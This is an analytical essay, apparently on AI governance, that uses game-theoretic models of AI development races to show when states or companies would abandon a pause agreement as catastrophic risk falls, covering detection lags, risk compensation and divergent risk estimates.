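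When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team always wins, with a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams (Δ/e), capped at 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 therefore means an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and halving the enmity reduces this to 60 per cent. With no lead at all, disaster is certain. The leader creates this risk even if the laggard doesn't gamble, because it drops its precautions until the laggard could overtake only by accepting more danger than victory is worth.

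A close race is thus the most dangerous kind in their model. The thresholds in Roussel and colleagues' paper suggest that it may also be the best time to agree on a pause. A mutual pause is stable when C is at least 1.6 if the states are level, but it takes 2.2 with a gap of 0.05 and 3.6 with a gap of 0.2. (Roussel and colleagues themselves describe Preemption as dominant between states that are neck and neck. By their own formulas, it reaches furthest at a gap of about 0.13, where it covers every C up to 3.1.)

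The two results are compatible. Armstrong and colleagues ask how reckless a race becomes once it is under way, and find that two evenly matched parties will race very recklessly. Roussel and colleagues ask whether anyone would start the race. They also allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. Armstrong and colleagues assume it is never worse than defeat by a hated rival, so neither side has much reason to hold back.

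Armstrong and colleagues find that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. In one example, two teams are bitter enemies, and each team's capability could lie anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent, because a team that finds itself weak takes risks. If each knows both capabilities, the chance is 42 per cent. Inspectors who verify an agreement will learn something about who is ahead, so they could make the race that follows a collapse more dangerous. But when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

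Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examine when a lagging state deploys a risky technology before it has learned how to minimise the danger. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners on safety for a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. They also find that when states are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can do less good than expected, or even cause harm, because it encourages states to use them.

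This agrees with the Subversion outcome for a laggard that is close behind, but the models disagree about one that is hopelessly behind. With a gap of 0.5, the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model has a 0.7 per cent chance of winning if both pause and 2.9 per cent if it races alone. It still races unless C is above 4.1, a higher threshold than at a gap of 0.2, because a failed attempt in their model costs nothing and endangers nobody, so even a tiny improvement in the odds is worth having. A real programme costs money and might cause an accident without ever coming close to winning. Stafford and colleagues' answer therefore seems more realistic, and it suggests watching a hostile state in second place more closely than one in tenth.

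Whether the laggard defects first also depends on how the agreement changes the parties' positions. In Roussel and colleagues' model, someone still builds superintelligence under a pause, but safely, and the frontrunner usually gets there first. A laggard 0.2 behind expects only 0.12 from complying, so it has little to lose by defecting.

Suppose instead that the agreement freezes development and that both states value the freeze at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing. The paper does not consider this case, but its other numbers can stay the same. The laggard would never race, because racing alone is worth at most 0.32 to it, even if catastrophe is no worse than losing. The frontrunner has a 97 per cent chance of winning if it races alone, and it prefers to do so whenever C is below about 2.2. The frontrunner therefore has more reason than the laggard to defect from a freeze, while the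 reverse is true of an agreement to finish slowly.

### Parties that disagree about the risk

The examples so far give both states the same estimate of the risk. In practice, a party with a low cutoff may still leave first if it estimates the risk as unusually low. Informed people disagree enormously about that risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent.

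Surveys show that the disagreement extends well beyond a few outspoken people. The research group AI Impacts has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its latest results, from December 2024. Asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the researchers gave a median answer of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more. Only about one in ten invited researchers responded, and the survey's organisers suspect that it underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies.

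The median had doubled in a year from the 5 per cent that Aarne and Petrie took as their starting point. The average had risen much less, from the 16.2 per cent that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the full report on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance above 10 per cent. Roussel and colleagues cite that survey to support their estimate of a 15 per cent risk from racing. Their estimate is a reasonable guess, but the survey asked about AI advances in general, not about what would happen in a race or under a moratorium.

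A government that consulted widely would average out much of this spread, but the estimate of one that consulted only a few people could depend heavily on whom it invited. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience nearly the same question, and the median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times that of the 2023 researchers. The audience was self-selected, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges. It would be hard to keep two governments in the same agreement if one's minister heard only from that audience and the other's only from LeCun.

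Parties can support the same policy despite such differences. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Two governments could both sign a halt because of the risk, even if one estimates it at 15 per cent and the other at 60. If both have a cutoff of 12 per cent, a modest safety advance could be enough to make the first government defect.

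Governments could also agree on a number and mean different things by it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median expert forecast of 62 per cent for a major AI-driven harm by 2050, defined as one that causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage. A state that would never risk its own destruction might accept an accident of that size in order to win.

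### One mistaken party is enough

Even if all parties have the same cutoff and honestly try to estimate the same risk, some will estimate it too low. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies what happens when any member of a group can act alone. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would be a mistake, but the twentieth disagrees and cools the planet alone.

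The outcome depends on the most optimistic judgment in the group, so the danger of a mistake grows with the number of members even if none of them is biased or selfish. If each of N members has a probability f of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same holds when any one member of a group can spoil a project that needs everyone's cooperation. An agreement that collapses when one party leaves is such a project.

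Several parties might each have a cutoff of 12 per cent when the true risk is 20 per cent. If their estimates are right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, each party has about a 5 per cent chance of estimating the risk below its cutoff. With five parties, the chance that at least one does so is about 25 per cent.

| True risk | One party | At least one of two | At least one of five |
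|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 5 per cent | 11 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 18 per cent | 12 per cent | 22 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 27 per cent | 47 per cent | 80 per cent |

If the true risk were 15 per cent, no party that knew the facts would gain by leaving, but an agreement among five parties would probably still fail. A large agreement is therefore likely to break before the risk falls to any party's cutoff.

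The table assumes that parties' errors are independent, so it may overstate the chance of a departure. Governments read much of the same research and would often make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance of a departure at a true risk of 20 per cent would stay at 5 per cent however many parties there were. But when their shared estimate was too low, all of them would want to leave at once.

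Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, some of which suit rivals better than others. The simplest is to pool evidence. This might help a good deal if part of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had encountered few of the main ideas in AI safety. Another remedy is for each party to accept the group's decision even when it disagrees. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped their research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could settle on safety guidelines. But they were colleagues, whereas a government that expects to gain from racing has no obvious reason to accept a majority vote of its competitors.

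An idea from auctions is more promising for rivals. The winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, so a sensible bidder offers less than its own estimate. Similarly, a party that alone thinks the risk is low should doubt its estimate. Suppose one of the five parties estimates the risk at 11 per cent and the other four average 20. If all five estimates are equally reliable, the best guess is their average, about 18 per cent, and the party should stay in the agreement. This holds even if the party cares only about itself, because it too would suffer the catastrophe.

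The correction works only if the party can learn the others' risk estimates, and rivals have reasons to misreport them. Their behaviour is less informative than honest reports would be. If the other four have cutoffs of 4 per cent, their continued compliance shows only that they put the risk above 4 per cent, which the party with an estimate of 11 per cent already believed.

A lone optimist is sometimes right, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed were behind much historical progress. The party with the best safety researchers might well be the first to notice that the danger had fallen, and a rule that every outlier should distrust its own judgment would delay that discovery. In an agreement on AI, however, defecting too early is much worse than waiting too long, because a party that waits can still change its mind.

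### Several cutoffs within one state

Different people within a state make different estimates, which Roussel and colleagues mention as a limit of their own model. The party in power in the United States also competes in a presidential election every four years, and a policy that helps it win may be bad for the country in the longer term. A president facing a close election might value a technological triumph far more or far less than the defence ministry does.

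Companies add to the variety of cutoffs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this is his personal view and that Anthropic has not officially given such a figure. A rival government could be badly wrong if it took his estimate for the company's and inferred that Anthropic would hold back.

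A state's effective cutoff depends on who can break the agreement without anyone else's consent. If a president, a ministry and a company must all approve a breakout, the state's cutoff is effectively the lowest of the three, but if any of them could start a hidden training run alone, it is the highest. Requiring joint approval also reduces the risk of leaving by mistake. Using the earlier figures for a true risk of 20 per cent, and again assuming independent errors, the chance that at least one of the three wrongly favours leaving is about 16 per cent, while the chance that all three do is about one in 6,000. Errors would be much less independent among offices that share intelligence reports and answer to the same leader, but a state that requires several of them to agree is still a safer partner than one where a single agency or company can act on its own.

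## What happens to an agreement as risk falls over time

The models so far mostly cover whether a party would defect now, at a given level of risk. But an agreement may run for years, during which safety research advances, the parties watch each other, and anyone who has slowed down can speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a rivalry with all three features. The players are two companies that care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

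### Two companies and a moving safety level

At every moment, each company chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety level, representing how much capability existing safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1 that neither company can influence. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the safety level. Once either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, which would end both companies' profits forever. The hazard rate, which is the probability of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, may stay constant or grow as the more capable company gets further above the safety level.

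Until then, a company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns e^(αA − βB). The company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β, so both companies earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh's figures use α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3. If the unit of time is a year, a company at full speed multiplies its profit by 7.4 in a year if its rival stands still, and by 2.7 if its rival keeps up. A hazard rate of 0.5 means a 39 per cent chance of disaster within a year.

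Suppose the companies start level with each other and with the safety level. If both race, they go at full speed forever. If both pace, they rise with the safety level at speed g and never face any danger. When the hazard rate is a constant λ, the two courses have these values per unit of current profit:

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard λ counteracts that growth as a higher discount rate would. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth the companies give up by pacing. If λ is lower, the companies cannot pace forever in any equilibrium, because either one can race and guarantee itself at least the racing value whatever its rival does.

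A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a company that is ahead of a rival determined to race. By slowing to the safety level, the leader gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. If the hazard is above this cutoff, the leader slows down for a while even though its rival never will, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria.

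| Speed of safety progress (g) | Only racing if the hazard is below | Both possible between | Pacing, but not universal racing, above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the hazard grows with distance above the safety level, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety level worth as much to the companies as it is under the growing hazard.

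With perfect monitoring, each company sees the other's speed at once and can respond before a lead builds up. Pacing therefore becomes impossible only when the hazard is so low that both companies would rather race together than pace together. The defection cutoff is the point at which they stop wanting the agreement, so they don't face a prisoner's dilemma.

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, and the leader is at the safety level with a small lead. If the leader expects its rival to start pacing after catching up, it slows down and lets the rival draw level. If it expects the rival to race forever, it races too, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down 0.3396, a difference of 1.5 per cent.

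Company leaders talk as if they were in this middle range. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), quotes a January 2026 exchange in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. Companies below the lower cutoff would have no reason to say yes, except to look responsible.

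### Why less danger and faster safety research have opposite effects

At g = 0.5, companies can sustain pacing when the hazard is 0.6, but not if it falls to 0.4. If the hazard stays at 0.6 and the safety level starts rising at 0.7, pacing becomes easier to sustain because the lower cutoff drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Successful safety research could cause both changes.

A lower hazard makes it less dangerous to be above the safety level, so companies stand to lose less by racing. A reliable emergency shutdown, for instance, might mostly lower the hazard of an unsafe system. A faster-rising safety level lets companies that pace move almost as fast as companies that race, so they have less to gain by racing. An alignment method that still works on the next generation of models would mostly make the safety level rise faster.

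Fudenberg and Koh show that the effective hazard divided by 1 − g determines which outcomes are possible. Pacing can last if this ratio is at least α − β, which is 1 in the example. If research cuts the hazard from 0.6 to 0.3, pacing can last only if g also rises from 0.5 to at least 0.7. A safety programme that produced shutdown switches much faster than it produced alignment methods could break an agreement that a slower but more balanced programme would have preserved.

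If the hazard grows with distance above the safety level, faster safety progress also helps a racing company, because the company stays closer to the safety level and faces less danger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the reduction in the gain from racing, provided that each further step above the safety level adds no more to the hazard than the one before. But the effect can be large enough to sustain racing. For example, if the hazard is 3 times the distance and the other numbers stay as before, universal racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. Greater patience also helps pacing when the hazard grows with distance, because patient companies give more weight to the late, most dangerous part of a race.

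These results assume that the companies respond only to current capabilities and the current safety level. If they could also respond to past behaviour, for example by racing forever after any violation, permanent pacing would still be impossible below the lower cutoff. Endless racing would be the only outcome there if the companies also discounted the future heavily enough. With α = 2 and β = 1, this second result requires r plus the effective hazard to exceed 5, so it doesn't cover the example with r = 3.

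Companies that respond to past behaviour can also cooperate in less safe ways. If the hazard is constant and lies between the cutoffs, and r plus the hazard is below α, patient companies can earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing. One develops at full speed while the other waits, and each tolerates its rival's turn because its own is coming. Both accept some danger that pacing would have avoided, so stable cooperation between rivals does not prove that they have kept the risk down.

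### Starting above the safety level

An agreement may come into force after capability has already passed the safety level. The companies then have to pause while safety research catches up. During the pause, the danger continues and profits don't grow.

Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, with g = 0.5, r = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.8, two companies that are level with each other will pause if safety research needs no more than about 0.10 years (36 days) to catch up. If it needs longer, they prefer to race forever, although they would have paced if they had started at the safety level. At a hazard of 1.5, they will wait up to 0.23 years (84 days). Greater danger makes them willing to wait longer, but even at high risk the agreement fails if the backlog is long enough.

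If one company is ahead, pacing also requires it to give up its lead. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader paces or pauses, sometimes after a final short period of racing. A leader that valued being ahead for its own sake would find this hard to accept. The model has no arrangement in which both companies pace and the leader keeps its lead, although a real leader would probably ask for one.

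### Safety gains spent on performance

In the pacing equilibrium, the companies use every improvement in safety to increase capability. Risk stays at zero because capability never passes the safety level. Without this limit on capability, companies may use safety gains to improve performance and end up no safer than before.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every company and government, yet some years later the systems in use are as risky as before. The explanation is risk compensation. When an activity becomes safer, people take more chances with it, as drivers may do when they wear seatbelts. Competition strengthens the effect because a company can use the extra safety to deploy a more powerful system than its rivals. The web app is an interactive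 version of a model of this effect that Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three co-authors built in 2022.

How much safety research lowers total risk depends on how much the companies were holding back. If they were already building the most powerful systems they could, they cannot raise performance further, so the research lowers risk by its full amount. If caution was holding them well below that limit, they may respond to a small safety improvement by raising performance until risk is back where it was. Total safety is certain to rise only when alignment becomes so easy that they reach the limit. In rare cases a safety improvement can even raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions.

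*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a related trade-off by setting a developer's safety equal to A × X^a × p^(−θ), where A is the productivity of its safety work, X is what it spends on safety, a sets the returns to that spending and p is the performance of its system. If θ is positive, higher performance makes the same level of safety more expensive. If θ = 1, a discovery that doubles A leaves safety unchanged when the developer also doubles performance.

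Companies may not now hold back enough for risk compensation to matter. A reader replying to *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers are going roughly as fast as they can, so safety work simply makes the world safer. That is plausible for much of the industry. But a safety agreement is meant to make developers hold back, so it would create the conditions in which risk compensation is strongest. As long as the agreement's limits stay fixed, the parties can't use a safety breakthrough to improve performance without breaking those limits, so the breakthrough gives them a reason to defect.

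This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's result that a lower hazard undermines pacing, but risk changes differently in the two models. In the model by Trager, Bova and their co-authors, companies adjust gradually, so total risk may hardly change as safety improves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies pace, at zero risk, until the hazard of racing falls below the cutoff. A small improvement in safety that takes the hazard below the cutoff makes them race, and the risk they run jumps from zero to almost 0.5 a year.

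Requiring companies to do more safety work would not necessarily prevent this. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they devote 5 per cent of their computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Forcing all three to devote 25 per cent lowers it to 53.6 per cent, whereas a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 per cent. The initial 75 per cent comes from a scenario, not from evidence, but the comparison suggests that requiring more safety work while leaving companies free to choose their speed reduces risk far less than a common rule on speed.

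### How long a defector can stay hidden

Companies often use AI models internally for some time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model by assuming that a rival sees new capability only after a fixed lag, L. A company that defects can then race for a time L while its rival still paces. By the time the rival responds, the defector has a permanent lead of (1 − g)L.

With a constant hazard λ, the value of defecting in this way is

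(1 − x)/(r − α + βg + λ) + x/(r − α + β + λ), where x = e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)L).

The first term covers the hidden period and the second covers the open race that follows. Pacing is an equilibrium as long as defecting is worth no more than pacing, which is worth 0.4 when g = 0.5 and r = 3. At a hazard of 0.8, defecting is worth 0.386 if the lag is 0.2 years, so both companies pace. If the lag is 0.5 years, defecting is worth 0.410 and the agreement fails. The next table uses the formula to give the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium for several hazard rates.

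| Hazard rate | Chance of disaster in a year | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 per cent | none |
| 0.6 | 45 per cent | 0.09 years (32 days) |
| 0.8 | 55 per cent | 0.35 years (127 days) |
| 0.9 | 59 per cent | 0.61 years (222 days) |
| 1.0 or more | 63 per cent or more | any |

The table, read from right to left, shows that slower detection raises the hazard rate below which the companies defect. If they saw each other's progress immediately, the agreement would survive until the hazard rate fell to 0.5, but if discovery takes 127 days, it fails at 0.8. Between those two rates, both companies prefer mutual pacing but can't sustain it, so the lag brings back the prisoner's dilemma that perfect monitoring had removed. An inspection system that was fast enough when the parties signed could therefore become too slow as the danger declined, even if its speed didn't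 change.

The number of days depends on using a year as the unit of time, which makes the companies very impatient. At r = 3, a profit one year away is worth only 5 per cent of the same profit today. If the unit is a decade, the discount rate is a more ordinary 0.3 a year, and a hazard of 0.8 per decade allows a lag of three and a half years. But capability then takes ten years, rather than one, to produce the same growth in profit. The safest reading is that a tolerable lag is short compared with the time in which a hidden programme could transform a company's position. The tolerable lag is also longer when companies are more patient, because they care more about the open race that follows discovery. With the year as the unit and a hazard of 0.8, lowering r from 3 to 1.5 raises the longest lag from 0.35 to 0.82 years.

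Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal research, roughly as Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to do. But their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, shows that faster detection doesn't always help. In its model, a company that stops developing can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If detection is very slow, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because neither company expects its rival to respond to a stop in time. If detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each company would like the other to stop first.

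Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. Somewhat faster detection can then eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because a company that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first. Still faster detection restores that equilibrium. A modest improvement in monitoring between rivals with moderate trust could therefore delay restraint if nothing else reassured them.

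Even if the risk stayed the same, the time available to respond to a violation would shrink. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a leading country that has paused and a follower six months behind. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme would progress faster the later it began. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it started when the pause began, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later.

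As the response time gets shorter, deterring a violation takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens in month 18.9 of the pause, when the response time drops to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. Gan proposes using the model to test a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a five-year pause by the United States and China. With the example's original numbers, the plan would fail in its second year.

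Gan holds the countries' values fixed in this example, so the agreement fails because computing power grows, not because the danger recedes. If both happened at once, the parties would have less time to respond and less reason to fear a race. Gan also finds that joint safety research, verified on both sides, extends the agreement to month 25.5. This is consistent with the finding that a lower hazard undermines pacing. The two countries do the research under the agreement, which makes cooperation more valuable, whereas a lower hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model helps only those who race.

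### Whether a foreseen crossing ends the agreement early

The parties may be able to predict when risk will fall below the threshold. Suppose researchers expect to finish a containment method in three years, and everyone knows it will bring the risk below that level. If each party wants to be the first to leave, the agreement might collapse before then.

Fudenberg and Koh also analyze a version of their model in which profits need not follow the simple formula, so the balance between pacing and racing can shift as capability grows. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is an equilibrium exactly when both companies value it at least as much as racing at every capability level they will pass through. So if either company would prefer racing at even one of those levels, however far off, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. The result doesn't show whether the companies would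 pace until they reached that level or start racing at once.

Game theorists have long studied the same problem in games that rivals repeat a known number of times. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. Neither can then reward cooperation in the second-to-last round, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

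The same reasoning applies to Fudenberg and Koh's companies, although their paper doesn't include this case. Suppose both plan to pace until a known date and then race. A company that secretly starts racing shortly before that date risks no punishment, because its rival will discover the violation only after the race has begun. Starting early raises its profit at an extra rate of (1 − g)α and exposes it to the hazard λ. With g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.8, a head start of 127 days raises its profits by 42 per cent but carries a 24 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so on balance it gains about 7 per cent. Its rival can make the same calculation, so both start early. That creates an earlier date to pre-empt, and the agreement unravels back to the beginning whatever end date they choose.

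This argument requires a detection lag, though a very short one is enough. If each company sees a violation immediately, defecting early only starts the race early, which neither wants while the hazard is above the lower cutoff. The argument also fails if the hazard stays above (1 − g)α until the crossing, because the danger of a head start then outweighs the profit. The halt between states A and B is a simpler example, since at a 30 per cent risk a state is worse off racing alone even if nobody ever punishes it. Knowing that the risk will be 5 per cent next year doesn't change that, unless starting early would also give that state a lead next year.

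Unravelling also depends on the breakthrough's date being predictable. If the breakthrough could come at any time and both companies would notice it at once, the chance that the agreement will soon end has the same effect as a higher discount rate, and weakens the agreement only by degrees. At a hazard of 0.8, the longest lag that sustains pacing is 127 days if no breakthrough is coming, 92 days if one will take a year on average, and 44 days if it will take ten weeks on average. A scheduled breakthrough destroys the agreement at any positive lag, which is a reason to be careful with agreements that expire on a fixed date.

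Another exception arises when the final game has two equilibria, one good and one bad. The parties can then reward earlier cooperation by agreeing to play the good one only if everybody has complied. This may help if the fall in risk is temporary, for instance because a new generation of models will bring new dangers, but not if the risk has fallen permanently and racing is the only equilibrium left.

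A party that expects danger to return has a reason to keep an agreement through a safe period. In the halt between states A and B, suppose the risk is 5 per cent this year and will return to 20 per cent next year. Next year, mutual restraint will be worth 0 to each state and mutual racing −10, and both are equilibria. If A races alone this year, it gains 7. But if B responds by racing next year, A has a 95 per cent chance of reaching that year and scoring −10, an expected loss of 9.5, so it does better to keep the halt. This assumes that racing this year wouldn't settle the rivalry and that B would carry out its threat. B might not, because racing would hurt it as much as A, and both would be tempted to forgive.

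Foresight can also encourage restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard never falls as capability grows. If companies can immediately see a rival stop, there is a level of capability beyond which each would stop if the other already had. Each company knows that its rival will follow if it stops at that level, so neither goes past it. Fudenberg and Koh use similar reasoning in the later paper to put an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date when safety progress is fairly fast and companies are fairly impatient. A company that pauses first can count on its rival's fear of disaster for some protection, which makes restraint more valuable at every earlier stage. These arguments depend on companies still fearing disaster in the later stages, but safety research under an agreement is supposed to remove the danger.

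### Two players, a known hazard and a love of profit

Real agreements would probably include more than two parties. The stopping argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of companies that can all see one another, but Gan finds that each company has a stronger incentive to race as the number of companies grows. One reason is that each bears a smaller share of the harm it adds. A company that never signed could also push capability past the safety level even if every member paced.

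The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard and the exact safety level. Actual parties could disagree about both, and one with a low enough estimate of the hazard would probably race regardless of what its rival promised. Even companies that agreed about the hazard could be uncertain about the safety level, so one that aimed for it could pass it by accident and appear to have cheated.

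Fudenberg and Koh model companies that care about a disaster only because it ends their own income, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies cared about any of the wider losses. But profits in their model also rise smoothly with capability, and nobody wins outright. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have much more to gain from a short lead. In Gan's simulation of three companies, most of the incentive to race comes from the contest to arrive first. Impatience and indifference to harm suffered by others justify less than a tenth of the extra danger that the companies accept to save a month. Gan chose the strength of the contest to match an assumed racing speed, so this proportion is not a measurement. But if states are in a similar contest, they would abandon an agreement at a higher hazard than Fudenberg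 and Koh's cutoffs suggest.

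## Why a party may defect while the risk is still too high for everyone else

A state that leaves an agreement because the danger has fallen might not be harming the rest of the world. It would suffer the catastrophe too, so if it is willing to take the chance, perhaps the risk is now low enough for everyone and the agreement has served its purpose.

A state that counts only what happens to itself may accept a risk that is far too high for others. In that case, its defection cutoff lies above the social cutoff, the level of risk below which the world as a whole would gain from going ahead. The two cutoffs would be the same if the state weighed gains and losses as the world does.

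### Counting only one's own share of the loss

Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world 1,000, of which one large state would bear 200. If the state breaks out and succeeds, it gains 50. Of that, 30 comes at the expense of rivals it can now dominate, so the world gains only 20. If p is the risk that the breakout ends in catastrophe, and compliance carries no risk, the state gains by defecting when

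50(1 − p) > 200p,

or when p is below 20 per cent. The world sets a gain of 20 against a loss of 1,000, so its cutoff is about 2 per cent.

| Risk of catastrophe | State's expected gain | World's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | −12.5 | −235 |
| 10 per cent | 25 | −82 |
| 1 per cent | 47.5 | 9.8 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, the state has a good reason to defect, but the rest of the world has an even better reason to stop it. Safety research would have to cut the risk to 2 per cent before their interests aligned.

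Even if humanity went extinct, a state would bear only part of the world's loss, because it can lose no more than everything it has. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) applies similar reasoning to individuals. A person's expected loss from taking such a risk can be small compared with the benefits, even if they care unusually much about humanity's future.

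Sharing the benefits could close the gap between the state's cutoff and the world's. If the state took nothing from its rivals, and its success brought other countries 200 on top of its own 50, the world's cutoff would also be 20 per cent. If other countries gained even more, the world would accept a higher risk than the state would. The state is too willing to gamble only when its share of the gain is larger than its share of the loss. A party that breaks an agreement to get ahead presumably expects a larger share of the gain than of the loss.

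### A race in which recklessness spreads

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) find a similar gap in *To regulate or not*, using a model in which nobody calculates a cutoff. The model is based on evolutionary game theory, in which successful behaviour spreads through imitation. Teams race towards supremacy in a field of AI. A careful team needs W steps to reach it. A reckless team skips precautions and works s times as fast, but with probability p it has a disaster and loses its earnings. In the main case, supremacy is close and so valuable that income along the way hardly matters.

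Han and colleagues measure payoffs per step. Two careful teams share the prize after W steps. Two reckless teams share it after W/s steps, so they earn s times as much per step but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both teams are better off being careful when

p > 1 − 1/s.

To see which behaviour spreads, suppose a team is equally likely to meet a careful or a reckless rival. A careful team gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless team gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a reckless one, which is three times as much in total, and it gets there s times as fast. Careful behaviour therefore spreads only when

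p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With five teams, the 3 in this condition becomes about 11.4, because one reckless team is enough to beat all the careful ones.

| Speed gain (s) | Care is better for all racers above | Care spreads above (two teams) | Care spreads above (five teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9 per cent | 70 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 1.5 | 33 per cent | 78 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 2 | 50 per cent | 83 per cent | 96 per cent |

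With two teams and a speed gain of 1.5, there is a band of risk, from 33 to 78 per cent, in which reckless behaviour becomes dominant even though all the racers would be better off if everyone took precautions. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and think regulation is necessary there.

The model also implies a defection cutoff, though the paper doesn't single it out. If one of two careful teams turns reckless, it gets the whole prize instead of half, so it gains by defecting when the risk p is below 1 − 1/(2s), where s is the speed gain. At a speed gain of 1.5, the cutoff is 67 per cent, twice the level below which recklessness is good for the racers as a group.

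Han and colleagues find that below the lower boundary, restraint reduces welfare and rules enforcing it do harm. A follow-up paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), adds that regulators should not punish unsafe behaviour in this region, but would struggle to tell whether a particular race falls within it.

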